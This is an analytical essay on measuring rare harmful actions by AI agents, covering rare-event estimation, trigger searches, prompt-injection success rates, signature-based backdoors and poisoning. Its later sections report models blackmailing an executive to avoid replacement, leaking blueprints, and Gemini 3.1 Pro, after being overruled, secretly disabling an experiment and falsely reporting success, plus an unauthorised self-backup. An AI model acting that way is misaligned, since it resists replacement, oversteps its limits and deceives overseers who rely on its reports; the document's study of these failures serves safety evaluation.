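P(event) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(reach Lₘ, given Lₘ₋₁).

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 samples, keeps the 100 with the highest scores and sets L₁ at the lowest score among them. The tester then makes altered copies of these 100 until there are 1,000 samples again, rejecting any change that takes a copy below L₁. The 100 highest-scoring samples then set L₂ in the same way, and the process repeats. If 200 of the 1,000 samples reach the event after five such rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.2, or two in a million. This takes about 5,500 samples if each alteration is accepted on the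 first try.

The altered samples have to appear with the right relative frequencies, or the estimate will be biased. The score also has to rise as the samples get closer to the event. If an agent deletes data when it reads a whole trigger phrase but shows no sign of doing so when it reads half, the method has no intermediate steps to use.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested splitting on Wu and Hilton's small transformers, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They used the margin as the score and altered the model's activations instead of its input text. To judge which alterations were plausible, they fitted a distribution with heavier tails than a normal curve to activations from ordinary inputs, so the result is a probability under that distribution. Some of the extreme activations may not correspond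 to any text, a problem similar to the one Mishra and colleagues proved for steered models.

The input-searching methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, a failure that Parulekar and Liu call "zero-estimate collapse". The zeros were clearly false here, because the 4.3 billion reference runs included inputs that produced those tokens. A developer with a real agent has no such reference, so they couldn't tell whether a zero meant that the agent was safe or that the search had failed.

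Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it usually overestimated. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer overestimates.

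An action with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so even the reference values are uncertain at that level. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety. They have not tested it on large models, natural prompts or actions that take more than one token.

Other researchers apply related ideas to whole answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* concentrates sampling on promising partial answers from the original model, so it does not require a less safe version. Dorman and colleagues use a random walk that favours unusual answers. According to Angell and colleagues, Dorman's group tested it on the readability of texts from a model trained on simple stories, so the experiments did not involve safety failures.

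### An estimate for artificial prompts

In September 2026, Eshra and colleagues presented RARETRAP, which applies splitting to models that outsiders can reach only by sending prompts. To define a distribution of prompts, it draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate, to turn them into a 40-token prompt. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts, which splitting needs. The team looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for answers that are almost entirely repetition, both of which waste computing power.

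One of the models was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. In the first sample, the longest tenth of answers were at least 878 tokens long. The next two levels were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final sample reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This estimate used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of ordinary samples would be expected to include about one such answer.

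The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extreme repetition was 5.0% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues explain that changing the surrogate changes the prompts, and therefore the quantity being measured. They regard their numbers as "controlled reference measures", not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

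A fixed surrogate still allows a fair comparison of two models on the same prompts, but it provides only weak evidence of the average rate in an office, where requests aren't generated from random numbers. The prompts were odd enough that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the first sample for Claude. The estimates agreed well with direct sampling in the four cases the team compared, but the team has not validated the method for much smaller probabilities.

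### Forecasting the most dangerous query

If a few queries account for most of the risk, a developer needs to know how dangerous the worst one will be after release, when there will be many more queries than in the test. Jones and colleagues try to forecast this from a small sample. They define a *tail quantile*, Q(n), as the elicitation probability reached or exceeded by only one query in n. Q(1,000) is therefore a rough forecast of the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries.

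The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p. For the highest scores, Jones and colleagues expect a straight line:

log(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b,

where ψ(n) is the score that corresponds to Q(n). They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

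On a straight line in these terms, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n increases tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives Q(100) = 0.01% and Q(1,000) = 0.1%. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n, the forecasts are as follows.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
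| 100 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

This method can never forecast a probability of zero. It needs positive elicitation probabilities to calculate the scores, and the line approaches a probability of 100% as n grows. If the observed probability is zero on every query, the method can't make a forecast.

In most experiments, the team avoided this problem by choosing a specific harmful sentence and calculating its probability directly from the token probabilities. This gives a positive number even if the model would practically never write the sentence, but it leaves out every other way of expressing the same information. The queries asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the team forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000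 to 90,000 queries.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The forecasts underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores.

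In a smaller experiment, closer to what a user would see, the team drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how often they contained a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts' average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 on questions where no tested prompt had made the bad option more likely than not. Choosing an option in a questionnaire is also quite different from taking the action with real tools.

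The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts to the model breaks this assumption, and so does a new kind of customer. The forecasts also assume that the risks of rarer queries follow the pattern of the ten highest risks in the test. A test of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly not include a trigger phrase as rare as Agent A's, so the fitted line will describe only the small differences in risk between ordinary tasks.

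Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion queries would span six orders of magnitude. They think forecasts could extend that far, but no experiment has confirmed it.

Angell and colleagues later replaced the single harmful sentence with their importance-sampling estimates, which cover all harmful answers. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But the split was random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both groups. The result shows that the method works on new wordings of familiar requests, which are easier than new kinds of request.

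### Adding up harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a limit without assuming anything about unseen behaviour. A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which every branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. If a partial answer is already harmful, every answer that continues it also counts as harmful, so they can add the partial answer's full probability to the harmful total.

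Suppose an agent begins its answer with a certain token 2% of the time, and 5% of those answers go on to a deletion command. This path has a probability of 0.1%. If a separate path through a script adds 0.02%, the probability of deletion is at least 0.12%, and further searching can only raise this lower bound. The team uses the model's activations to decide which paths to explore first. The lower bound is still valid if they choose poorly, but it may be further below the true probability.

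In one experiment, the team asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of about 5% on their probability. With the same budget, the tree search showed that the probability was at least four in ten million, so the lack of harmful answers in the sample did not mean the probability was zero.

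Softmax alone would have guaranteed a probability above zero, but the experiments kept only the 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step, which could have made the probability of harm exactly zero. They still found a harmful path, so the probability was above zero in this case.

A positive lower bound may still be too small to matter in practice. For a similar question put to Phi-4 at a temperature of 0.4, the bound was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. If the true probability were that small, a service giving a billion answers a second would take more than 10¹⁶ years, on average, to produce one harmful answer. But sampling gave an upper limit of 26% in the same test, so the two limits leave nearly every practical question open. At a temperature of 0.2, the lower bound was zero, which is a valid lower bound for any model and so provides no evidence of safety.

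The bounds also depend on the judge's accuracy. In these experiments, the judge flagged any answer that contained a word from a short list. For a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, some of the flagged answers included a warning that this was illegal. With such a judge, the method gives a reliable lower bound on the probability that an answer contains a listed word. That probability may be higher than the probability of real harm.

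Adding up the probabilities of the harmless answers a search finds and subtracting the total from 1 would give an upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer. But the bound would reach zero only if the search accounted for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁶⁰¹ sequences of 128 tokens, and the result would apply to only one prompt.

| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes | Why it cannot certify zero |
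|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The rate on one input, or over an input distribution | The altered model or inputs produce the important failures often enough | It returns zero when it finds no failures |
| Activation extrapolation | The rate over an input distribution | The fitted distribution also describes extreme cases | An unusual input may follow a different pattern |
| Multilevel splitting | The rate over an input distribution, or under a distribution fitted to activations | The score rises towards the event, and the altered samples have the right frequencies | The samples may never reach the event |
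| RARETRAP | The rate over artificial prompts | As for splitting, and the artificial prompts are the relevant ones | Other prompts may cause the behaviour |
| Extreme-value forecasting | The highest elicitation probability among n queries | Test and deployment queries match, and the line continues | It needs positive probabilities and forecasts only positive ones |
| Sound lower bounds | The lowest possible rate on one input | The judge is right | A lower bound of zero is true of every model |

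## Searching for inputs that trigger the action

A test that draws inputs at random will probably miss a rare trigger. A tester can instead look for one deliberately by running the agent on inputs that seem likely to cause the action and using the results to choose the next ones. Software engineers have long distinguished these two activities, which Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, call operational testing and debug testing. Operational testing measures how reliable a program is, and it requires test cases drawn at random from expected use. Debug testing looks for defects to remove and tends to ignore that requirement.

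Random testing estimates the average rate of the action, while a search gives a lower bound on the worst-case rate. If a tester finds an input on which the agent deletes files 40% of the time, the worst-case rate is at least 40%, and higher if a worse input exists. The search doesn't measure how often users will send such an input.

### What a successful search proves

A single failure during a search does not prove that the input is a trigger. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 runs whatever the input, and a tester tries 10,000 inputs once each. About ten inputs will produce a failure and look like triggers. The tester can check these inputs by rerunning them. If the agent fails in all 20 new runs on one input, the 95% lower limit on that input's elicitation probability is 0.05^(1/20), or 86%.

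In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find single prompts that made six open-weight models misbehave, and grouped the results into more than 1,300 patterns. When they resampled the prompts, some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others nearly every time. Many of the prompts look ordinary. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English to analyse whether to throw someone off an overcrowded lifeboat, and the team does not know why.

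Searches also find the judge's mistakes. Testers can correct the results of a random test for the judge's known rate of false alarms, but a search for whatever the judge flags can collect mainly false alarms. An early version of the WeirdChat judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm, so people had to review the search results and revise the judge's instructions over several rounds.

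A search also yields a failure rate, but that rate depends on the searcher's skill as well as on the agent. *CART* (2026) compares an adaptive search with a replay of the fixed test cases it started from. The search usually produced a higher failure rate, by an amount that varied between models. A developer therefore cannot estimate the failure rate under attack by multiplying the fixed-case rate by a standard factor.

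### How an attacker changes the average

Suppose a share s of an agent's inputs comes from an attacker who uses a trigger with elicitation probability w, and the agent's average rate on all other inputs is r. The new average rate is

s · w + (1 − s) · r.

Agent A's trigger phrase, for example, appears in one ordinary task in ten million, so the agent would delete data about 100 times in a billion ordinary tasks. If one task in 100,000 comes from an attacker who knows the phrase, the expected number of deletions rises to about 10,100. Making the phrase a thousand times rarer in ordinary text would lower that total by only about 1%, because the attacker's tasks would still contain it.

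Attackers can also try repeatedly. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for such attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by then.

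With the same independent 17.8% chance of success on every attempt, more than 99% of attacks would have succeeded within 30 attempts. The actual success rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that some attacks were far easier than others.

### Failures concentrated on a few inputs

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows this kind of concentration in answers to medical questions. The study tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. The models chose such an option 12.0% of the time when they saw only the question, and 2.6% of the time when they also saw a short explanation written by a clinician.

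The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so 2.6% is close to the best rate that better evidence could produce, and a hospital should expect a higher rate in practice. Adding one distracting sentence to the explanation raised the rate to 3.5%.

Without the explanations, the 15 worst questions had high-risk error rates of 52.9% to 97.1%. On the worst question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. The 15 questions made up 7.5% of the test but accounted for about 46% of its high-risk errors. The high-risk error rate on the other 185 questions was about 7%.

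Wind and colleagues averaged each question's rate of high-risk errors over six conditions, including the one with the clinicians' explanations, and several questions had averages above 60%. This does not show that the explanations failed on those questions, because a question with no high-risk errors in that condition would still average 60% if its rate in the other five was 72%.

These rates are also shares of models. In the main experiment, each model gave its top-ranked answer once, so a rate of 97.1% for a question means that nearly all the models failed on it, not that any one model fails on it 97.1% of the time. For a hospital that uses one of the models that failed, the question is a trigger with an elicitation probability close to 1. Asking several models offers limited protection. In groups of three models given no added evidence, all three gave the same wrong answer to 5.9% of the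 questions on average.

### Harm from ordinary requests

An agent can encounter a trigger even when no attacker supplies one. Computer-use agents operate a desktop much as a person does. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoElicit, a system that searches for harmless requests that lead these agents to do damage. (A different Jones made the extreme-value forecasts.)

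AutoElicit started with 66 ordinary tasks from a public benchmark. For each task, a language model suggested harms that could plausibly occur and small changes of wording that might make them more likely, which gave 361 starting points. AutoElicit then ran the agent on each reworded request and had other models judge the agent's actions. If no harm occurred, it revised the wording and tried again, for up to ten rounds. Each wording had to pass a check that it was realistic, had a safe interpretation and did not ask for the harm.

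In one example, a user wanted an account with restricted access, and the agent changed the login settings for the whole machine, which made the machine easier to attack. Vague requests to clean up led agents to delete too much.

| Agent | Starting points that led to harm, operating-system tasks | Starting points that led to harm, tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
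| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 86.7% |

These percentages measure how often the search succeeded. They don't estimate how often ordinary requests cause harm, because AutoElicit selected the wordings based on the results they produced.

For Haiku and Operator, the team counted only tasks on which the agent had done no harm in five runs with the original wording. This filter is weak because five clean runs leave an upper limit of 45% on the rate of harm for each task. An agent that does harm in 10% of runs on a task would pass the filter 59% of the time, and ten more runs with the same wording would have a 65% chance of producing harm at least once. Some of AutoElicit's successes may therefore come from repetition rather than the new wording.

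The automated judge also counted too many successes. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of those they checked. In a separate test of Opus 4.5 on 30 of the most severe operating-system cases, the judge counted 28 successes and the reviewers confirmed 17.

Seventeen confirmed cases are enough to show that harmless requests can cause serious damage. The weaknesses were not limited to one model. The team tried 117 confirmed wordings three times each on seven other agents, and between 35.0% and 53.8% of the wordings led to harm at least once, depending on the agent.

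### Whether the failures found are typical

A search finds the failures that are easiest for it to find, which may differ from the ones that users will meet. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested whether any method could produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour cheaply. If p(y) is the probability that a model writes transcript y, and P(S) is the total probability of all transcripts that show behaviour S, then each of those transcripts should appear among the examples with probability

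p(y) / P(S).

Sampling from the model until the behaviour occurs gives exactly these proportions, but each example takes 1/P(S) samples on average, or 100,000 for a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000.

The team generated a billion responses from a small open model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and labelled them for seven behaviours that software can recognise, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour in which the behaviour's probability ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. They compared each method's examples with genuine examples from the billion responses.

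No method was both quick and faithful. Adding an instruction to the prompt or steering the model's activations gave results quickly, but they hardly improved beyond about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples matched those results after about a million runs and kept improving, but a tester has to find the examples first.

In one example, the undesired behaviour was swearing, and the prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means. In a genuine failure, the model swore while explaining the phrase. A model with an added instruction insulted the user, and a steered model wrote gibberish. Training the model to stop insulting users might not fix the genuine failure.

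In this benchmark, methods with more realistic examples also gave more accurate probability estimates when used for importance sampling. The main tests used responses of at most 50 tokens, and every method did worse on two behaviours that required longer responses and an LLM judge. Long agent runs are likely to be even harder.

### Why an unsuccessful search is weak evidence

The value of an unsuccessful search depends on how likely it was to find a trigger if one existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a trigger. If the search would find an existing trigger 95% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 5%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 41%.

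Developers rarely know this success rate. They can estimate it by planting triggers in copies of the agent and counting how many the searchers find, but the agent's own triggers may be harder to find than the planted ones.

Nobody can try every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. Testers therefore rely on clues, such as a rewording that brings the agent a little closer to the action. Some behaviours provide no such clues. Xun and colleagues point out that an agent either tries to hack a website or does not, so a tester may see no sign of progress before the first success. Reading the inputs may not help either, as few people would expect the lifeboat question to get an answer in Russian.

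An agent that performs well on ordinary inputs may still take the undesired action on others. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that even systems with superhuman skill in a narrow domain, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for prompt injection in July 2026, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is stronger evidence than 129 ordinary web pages would provide, because the tests were attempts to make the agent fail. The rule of three would put an upper limit of 2.3% on the attack success rate, but only if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face. Future attackers can study the model and design attacks that the testers did not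 think of. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

A dishonest trainer can hide a trigger so well that no practical search will find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as different last digits in the loan amount, guarantees approval. It then sells applicants the details of what to change. The bank's accuracy tests look normal because applications with these changes practically never occur by chance.

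One way to do this uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks its input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. To find any difference from the original model, a tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Seeing some altered applications would not let the tester make new ones.

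Access to the model's parameters may not help the search. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a dishonest trainer who follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. For two simple learning methods, they prove that no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from a clean one, even with the parameters and the training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

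The bank could try to disable a trigger without finding it. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the bank knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Training the model further may fail, because a dishonest trainer can design the signature-based triggers to keep working afterward.

These results are about classifiers, and the proofs for testers with full access do not cover the transformers that current agents use. The results also assume a dishonest trainer, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces such triggers. But they show that, under the same assumptions, no efficient test can certify every possible model as free of triggers.

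An attacker who can only tamper with training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a trigger solely through the labels on training examples. The attack works only if the model learns from training which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every effective trigger.

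However, the defender must already have examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests that these could come from red teaming or from investigations after an incident. A tester whose search has found nothing has no examples, so the result offers little help in finding the first one.

### How hard it is to prove that no trigger exists

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that proving a highly capable system safe on every input is infeasible. According to one of the paper's theorems, verifying perfect safety is *coNP-complete*. Every "no" answer to a coNP problem has a proof that can be checked quickly. Here, that proof is a single input on which the agent does harm. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, and no known method solves every case of them quickly.

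The proof starts with a logical formula containing yes-or-no variables. A hypothetical agent reads a value for each variable, acts safely if the formula is true for those values, and does harm if it is false. The agent is safe on every input only if the formula is always true. A fast way to verify any agent would therefore also be a fast way to check whether any formula is always true. With 100 variables, trying every combination would take about 10³⁰ checks.

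Yao assumes safety means causing no catastrophic harm on any input, which is a reasonable requirement for an agent that attackers can reach. Yao also assumes the system can represent practically any rule, which is roughly true of modern networks. But the theorem is about a method that works for every agent such a system could represent. A developer has to verify only one agent, and can design it to be easy to verify, for example by giving it no way to delete files.

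Yao extends the result to small non-zero error rates, but only to tolerances below the smallest possible non-zero error rate. For the agent built from a formula, that rate is one input in 2ⁿ. A tolerance of one in a billion is below this only if n is less than 30, and a computer can then try all the combinations. For larger n, three billion clean trials would be enough by the rule of three, however large n is. Yao places a tolerance of one in a billion in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system, but the theorem does not support this, because the smallest possible non-zero error rate falls as the system grows.

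Yao defends focusing on worst cases by arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals would itself look for gaps in its safeguards. That is a good reason to care about every input, but it isn't a reason to assume that a particular agent is among the hardest to verify.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows how much such results depend on their assumptions. It studies whether any input makes a certain kind of transformer give a chosen answer. For some idealised transformers, no algorithm can always settle this, but one can if the input has a maximum length or the computer stores numbers with fixed precision. Real agents have both limits, so the question can be settled in principle, although the computation could take far too long.

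### Whether to plan for the worst case

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research must set limits on the worst outcomes. It compares this with nuclear regulation, which requires several layers of defence instead of relying on expected outcomes.

Some alignment researchers defend a narrower version of this demand. A powerful system could do irreversible damage before anyone can correct it, so good average behaviour in training is not enough. But they do not expect developers to prevent every mistake an agent might make in an unfamiliar situation, which is probably impossible. They worry more about an agent that remains competent there but pursues a goal nobody intended, and they hope developers can rule out this failure even in the worst case.

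Developers could search for such failures and train the agent to avoid them, but the agent will run for longer in deployment than they can test it. Suppose the Nth failure appears after 2ᴺ seconds of total running time. Testing one copy for a year would uncover 24 failures, while a million copies running for a year would encounter 44.

Examining a model's internal computations might reveal that it could competently carry out a harmful plan, even if no one has found the input that triggers it. Training makes a model competent only at what it practises, so the abilities behind a harmful plan should also be active on some of the training data. Sceptics doubt that anyone could ever be sure of having found every dangerous mechanism this way.

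People also plan for the worst case for different reasons, which they often confuse. One is that an opponent is looking for weaknesses. Even if only a tiny share of inputs is dangerous, the opponent will choose from that share. Another is the worry that most of the models training could produce are unsafe. In that case the share of safe models matters, because if half were safe and training favoured neither half, the chance of getting a safe one would be 50%.

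Cryptographers assume that someone intercepts every message because a method that works under this assumption also works in easier conditions. They are not predicting that it will happen. A researcher may also study a pessimistic scenario, even if it is unlikely, because the work would make the most difference there. Finally, many unlikely problems can add up. If 100 independent problems each have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 63%. Of all these reasons, only the presence of an opponent justifies using the worst-case rate to forecast how often the agent will fail.

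In many deployments, such as sorting a company's own archive, nobody is trying to make the agent fail. The expected number of failures is then the average failure rate multiplied by the number of inputs, and a trigger that never appears does no harm. Requiring a guarantee for every possible input could rule out every useful agent. A more practical standard is the highest risk among the inputs the agent will probably receive, which extreme-value forecasts try to estimate.

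However, the average rate may not be low even without an opponent. Xun and colleagues cite cases where agents tried to hack government websites during ordinary data retrieval tasks. It can also be hard to establish that there is no opponent. If the company's agent starts to process incoming invoices, anyone who can send an invoice can write part of its input. A developer who relies on the average rate therefore has to know who can write the text the agent reads.

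## Checking whether a zero on one test holds in other situations

Developers who have trained an undesired action down to zero on one test still need to check whether the improvement carries over, because even an agent that nobody attacks will meet situations they never tested. A model trained on scenarios that resemble the test can score zero there and still misbehave elsewhere. Training on the reasons for good behaviour has so far carried over better, although researchers still find new failures when they look for them.

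### The blackmail test

Blackmail is the best-documented case. In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies the role of Alex, an agent that reads and sends email at a fictional company. The emails show that an executive called Kyle plans to replace Alex that day and is having an affair. They also imply that colleagues have already failed to change his mind and that the chief executive cannot be reached. Anthropic wrote the emails to make blackmail look like the only way to stop the replacement, but it did not tell the models to blackmail anyone.

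Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more often, then ran each version 100 times on each model. In the main version, Alex was instructed to serve American interests, but its company was moving away from that goal. A second version removed the goal but kept the threat of replacement. A third scenario had a conflict of goals but no threat, and gave the model a chance to leak a military contractor's confidential blueprints to a competitor.

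| Model | Blackmail, goal conflict and threat | Blackmail, threat only | Leaking, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

A developer who had tested GPT-4.1 only with the threat of replacement would have seen almost no blackmail. If a hundred runs had shown none, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3%, which may well be right for that version of the scenario. When the scenario also gave the model a conflicting goal, the rate was 80%. Llama 4 Maverick had a rate of zero in the main version, but a small addition to the prompt raised it to 12%. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone.

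An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still too high.

### Training the behaviour away

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* attributes the problem largely to a gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. The team thinks that in an unfamiliar agent scenario, the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In line with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

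The team then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often they misbehaved, on average, across three tests covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with responses that avoid the bad action | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
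| Nearly three times as much data of the same kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The second row is surprising because all of the roughly 10,000 examples showed an assistant declining to do something very similar to what the tests measured. For the better result in the third row, the team gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the example responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. With these instructions, the model explained why the bad action was wrong, whereas in the earlier responses it had often just ignored the action. The team removed the instructions before training.

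In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma, and the assistant has no tools and takes no action. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. The team credits the step with a 19-fold reduction, which implies a final rate of about 1%, but the post's introduction says that the advice data reduced misalignment "to zero".

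### What carried over

As the first section noted, the gains from training on scenarios like the tests did not extend to separate audits. The team calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. In an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of the ethical dilemmas it faces, and 5% of those dilemmas resemble the test. If training cuts its rate on dilemmas like the test from 22% to 1% and changes nothing else, its overall rate falls only to about 21%. The developer sees a 95% improvement on the test but has lost the best warning of the misbehavior that remains.

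Something similar happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it and Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from the training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. So the two models' blackmail scores were a poor guide to which would behave better elsewhere. Anthropic reports a run of models that scored zero on blackmail, and the first was Haiku 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios like the test.

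The team had more success with training that looked nothing like the tests. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. In another experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was written to address blackmail. Similar gains persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety conversations made the models improve faster on the agent tests.

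These results are better evidence of a general change than a zero after training on similar scenarios. A model that has practised declining blackmail may have learned only to recognise that situation, but one that improves after practising giving advice about copyright disputes must have learned something that applies more widely. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a similar success with training methods that AI agents devised for ten problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

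An unfamiliar test gradually loses its value if developers use it to choose between training methods. Suppose 20 methods all leave a true misbehaviour rate of 5%, and a developer tests each with 50 runs. Each method has about an 8% chance of showing no misbehaviour, so there is an 80% chance that at least one of them will show none. Anthropic's team compared many datasets on the same three tests. New runs would correct for luck, but the winning method might still work better on these tests than on others, and only a different test could reveal that.

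The team mostly experimented on small and medium-sized Claude models, and does not claim that its methods will keep working as models improve. Others at Anthropic are less optimistic about training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successes above are compatible with this view because they came from trying many methods, most of which worked less well.

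### New scenarios in 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures that the blackmail test did not cover. They invented situations where an agent could do harm, simulated them with another model playing the people and the tools, and read the transcripts. When they found something alarming, they ran the same scenario 20 times on each of a dozen models.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional project at Google DeepMind to remove a model's internal representations of its own states. Gemini objected to the experiment, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini then noticed that the training program would load any file with the right name from a certain folder without checking its contents. It put a file of zeros there, so the program ran normally but removed nothing. Gemini reported a successful run and admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly whether the run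 had used the approved file.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 committed the only other covert act, making an unauthorised backup in one run. The other ten models committed no covert sabotage in 200 runs, although they often interfered openly, as the first section described.

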